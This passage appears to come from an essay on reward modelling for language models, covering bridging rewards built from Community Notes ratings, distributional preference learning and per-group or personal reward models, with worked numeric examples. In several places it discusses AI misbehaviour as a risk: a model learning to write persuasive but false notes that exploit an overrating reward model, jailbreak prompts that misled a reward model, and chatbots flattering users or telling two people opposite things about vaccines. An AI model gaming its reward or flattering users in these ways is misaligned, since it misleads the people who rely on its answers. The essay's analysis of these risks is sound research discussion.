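Community ratings can also train the models that write notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how several types of people would rate a draft note. The system would calculate the note intercept from these predictions and use it as the reward.

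This can change which draft wins. Suppose camp A supplies 70% of the raters, and the predicted ratings of two drafts are as follows:

| Draft | Camp A | Camp B | Average over raters | Intercept, with a mean of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A reward based on the average would favour the pointed draft, while the bridging reward favours the neutral one. The bridging reward requires data in which the same people rate many items, not just upvote totals, so that the program can learn who usually disagrees.

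Li and colleagues worry that a model could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. Bridging doesn't protect against this if both camps believe the same false note, because the formula measures only their agreement. Reinforcement learning makes the problem more likely, since it trains the model towards whatever the reward model overrates. They also expect that a model trained only to maximise the intercept would end up writing in a bland, inoffensive style, so they suggest rewarding new approaches as well.

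SpaceXAI has since trained a version of Grok on Community Notes data, and the Community Writer uses it alongside an ordinary Grok model. The whole system's success is encouraging, but it also depends on the choice of posts, the filters and the deletions, so we can't tell from it how much the training on ratings contributed. Outside researchers may find this hard to test, because X forbids using its content to train or fine-tune large general-purpose models.

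*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, training on preference pairs derived from citations. Citations reflect a community's behaviour, but a citation count is more like an upvote total than a bridging score, because it doesn't show whether the people who cite a paper usually disagree.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

Bridging still produces one score, so it hides how strongly people disagree about an item. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning to keep that information. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each reply. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B is

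$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*.

Suppose people's scores for reply A have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while their scores for reply B have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 53% of people would prefer A. But the 10th percentile score is −2.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A developer who wants to avoid replies that some people strongly dislike would therefore choose B.

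The method was most useful for the jailbreak prompts that had misled the reward model trained on mixed data. It gives a helpful but harmful reply a wide range of scores, because some annotators were judging helpfulness and others harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that choosing replies by a low percentile of those scores, instead of the average, reduced the problem. Developers can also treat a wide range as a sign that the votes combine different standards or groups.

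The strongest objection is that comparisons reveal little about how large the spread is. A 53% preference for A would also fit two replies with means only 0.05 apart and standard deviations of 0.5. Comparisons with other replies help distinguish these explanations, but only if the assumed shape of the distribution is roughly right. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the method estimates the distribution accurately.

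Choosing by a low percentile also requires knowing how well off each reply leaves people, which comparisons don't show. In the college-aid example, the same votes can lead to either choice, depending on which reply we assign a value of 0 for everyone. If leaving out the Pell Grant is 0, mentioning it has a 10th percentile of −1, the small loss to most users, so the cautious choice is to leave it out. If mentioning it is 0, leaving it out has a 10th percentile of −20, the large loss to the fifth of users who need the grant, so the cautious choice is to mention it.

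### Separate rewards for groups or individuals

Developers could also train a separate reward model for each group instead of looking for one answer. In the earlier example, people who like detail would get the long reply and people who dislike it would get the brief one. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, models learned a simulated person's values from varied replies, which suggests that this can work.

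The main difficulty is choosing the groups. People's values vary so much within a country or a race that a reward model for "Italians" or "Black users" would misrepresent many of the people it is supposed to serve. Small groups also provide little training data. If a group supplies 1% of 100,000 comparisons, its reward model has only 1,000 to learn from.

Personal reward models avoid assigning people to groups, but they have even less data for each person. Community Alignment, an unusually large data set, contains about 65 comparisons per annotator. A personal model therefore has to learn mostly from everyone's data and fit only a few numbers to each individual. Veit and colleagues' hashtag model became much more accurate this way, but predicting someone's next hashtag is easier than working out which advice they would value.

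The Community Notes formula is a small personal model, since it predicts how each rater will respond to each note. Bridging uses the note intercept and ignores the match between the rater and the note, while a personal reward includes both. For someone in camp A, the formula predicts a rating of 1.0 for the partisan note and 0.9 for the shared one, so a personal reward would favour the partisan note, even if it is false.

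The most serious objection to personal rewards is that they can reinforce what each user already believes. A chatbot trained on them could tell two people opposite things about the same vaccine and get a high score from both. OpenAI's experience with flattery suggests that this danger exists even when everyone shares one reward.

A developer can reduce the risk by personalising only the length, tone and language of replies, and judging factual claims by the same standard for everyone. But a vote for a reply doesn't show whether the voter liked its brevity or its claim about vaccines, so annotators would have to rate style and accuracy separately, and people with the relevant knowledge would have to check the facts.
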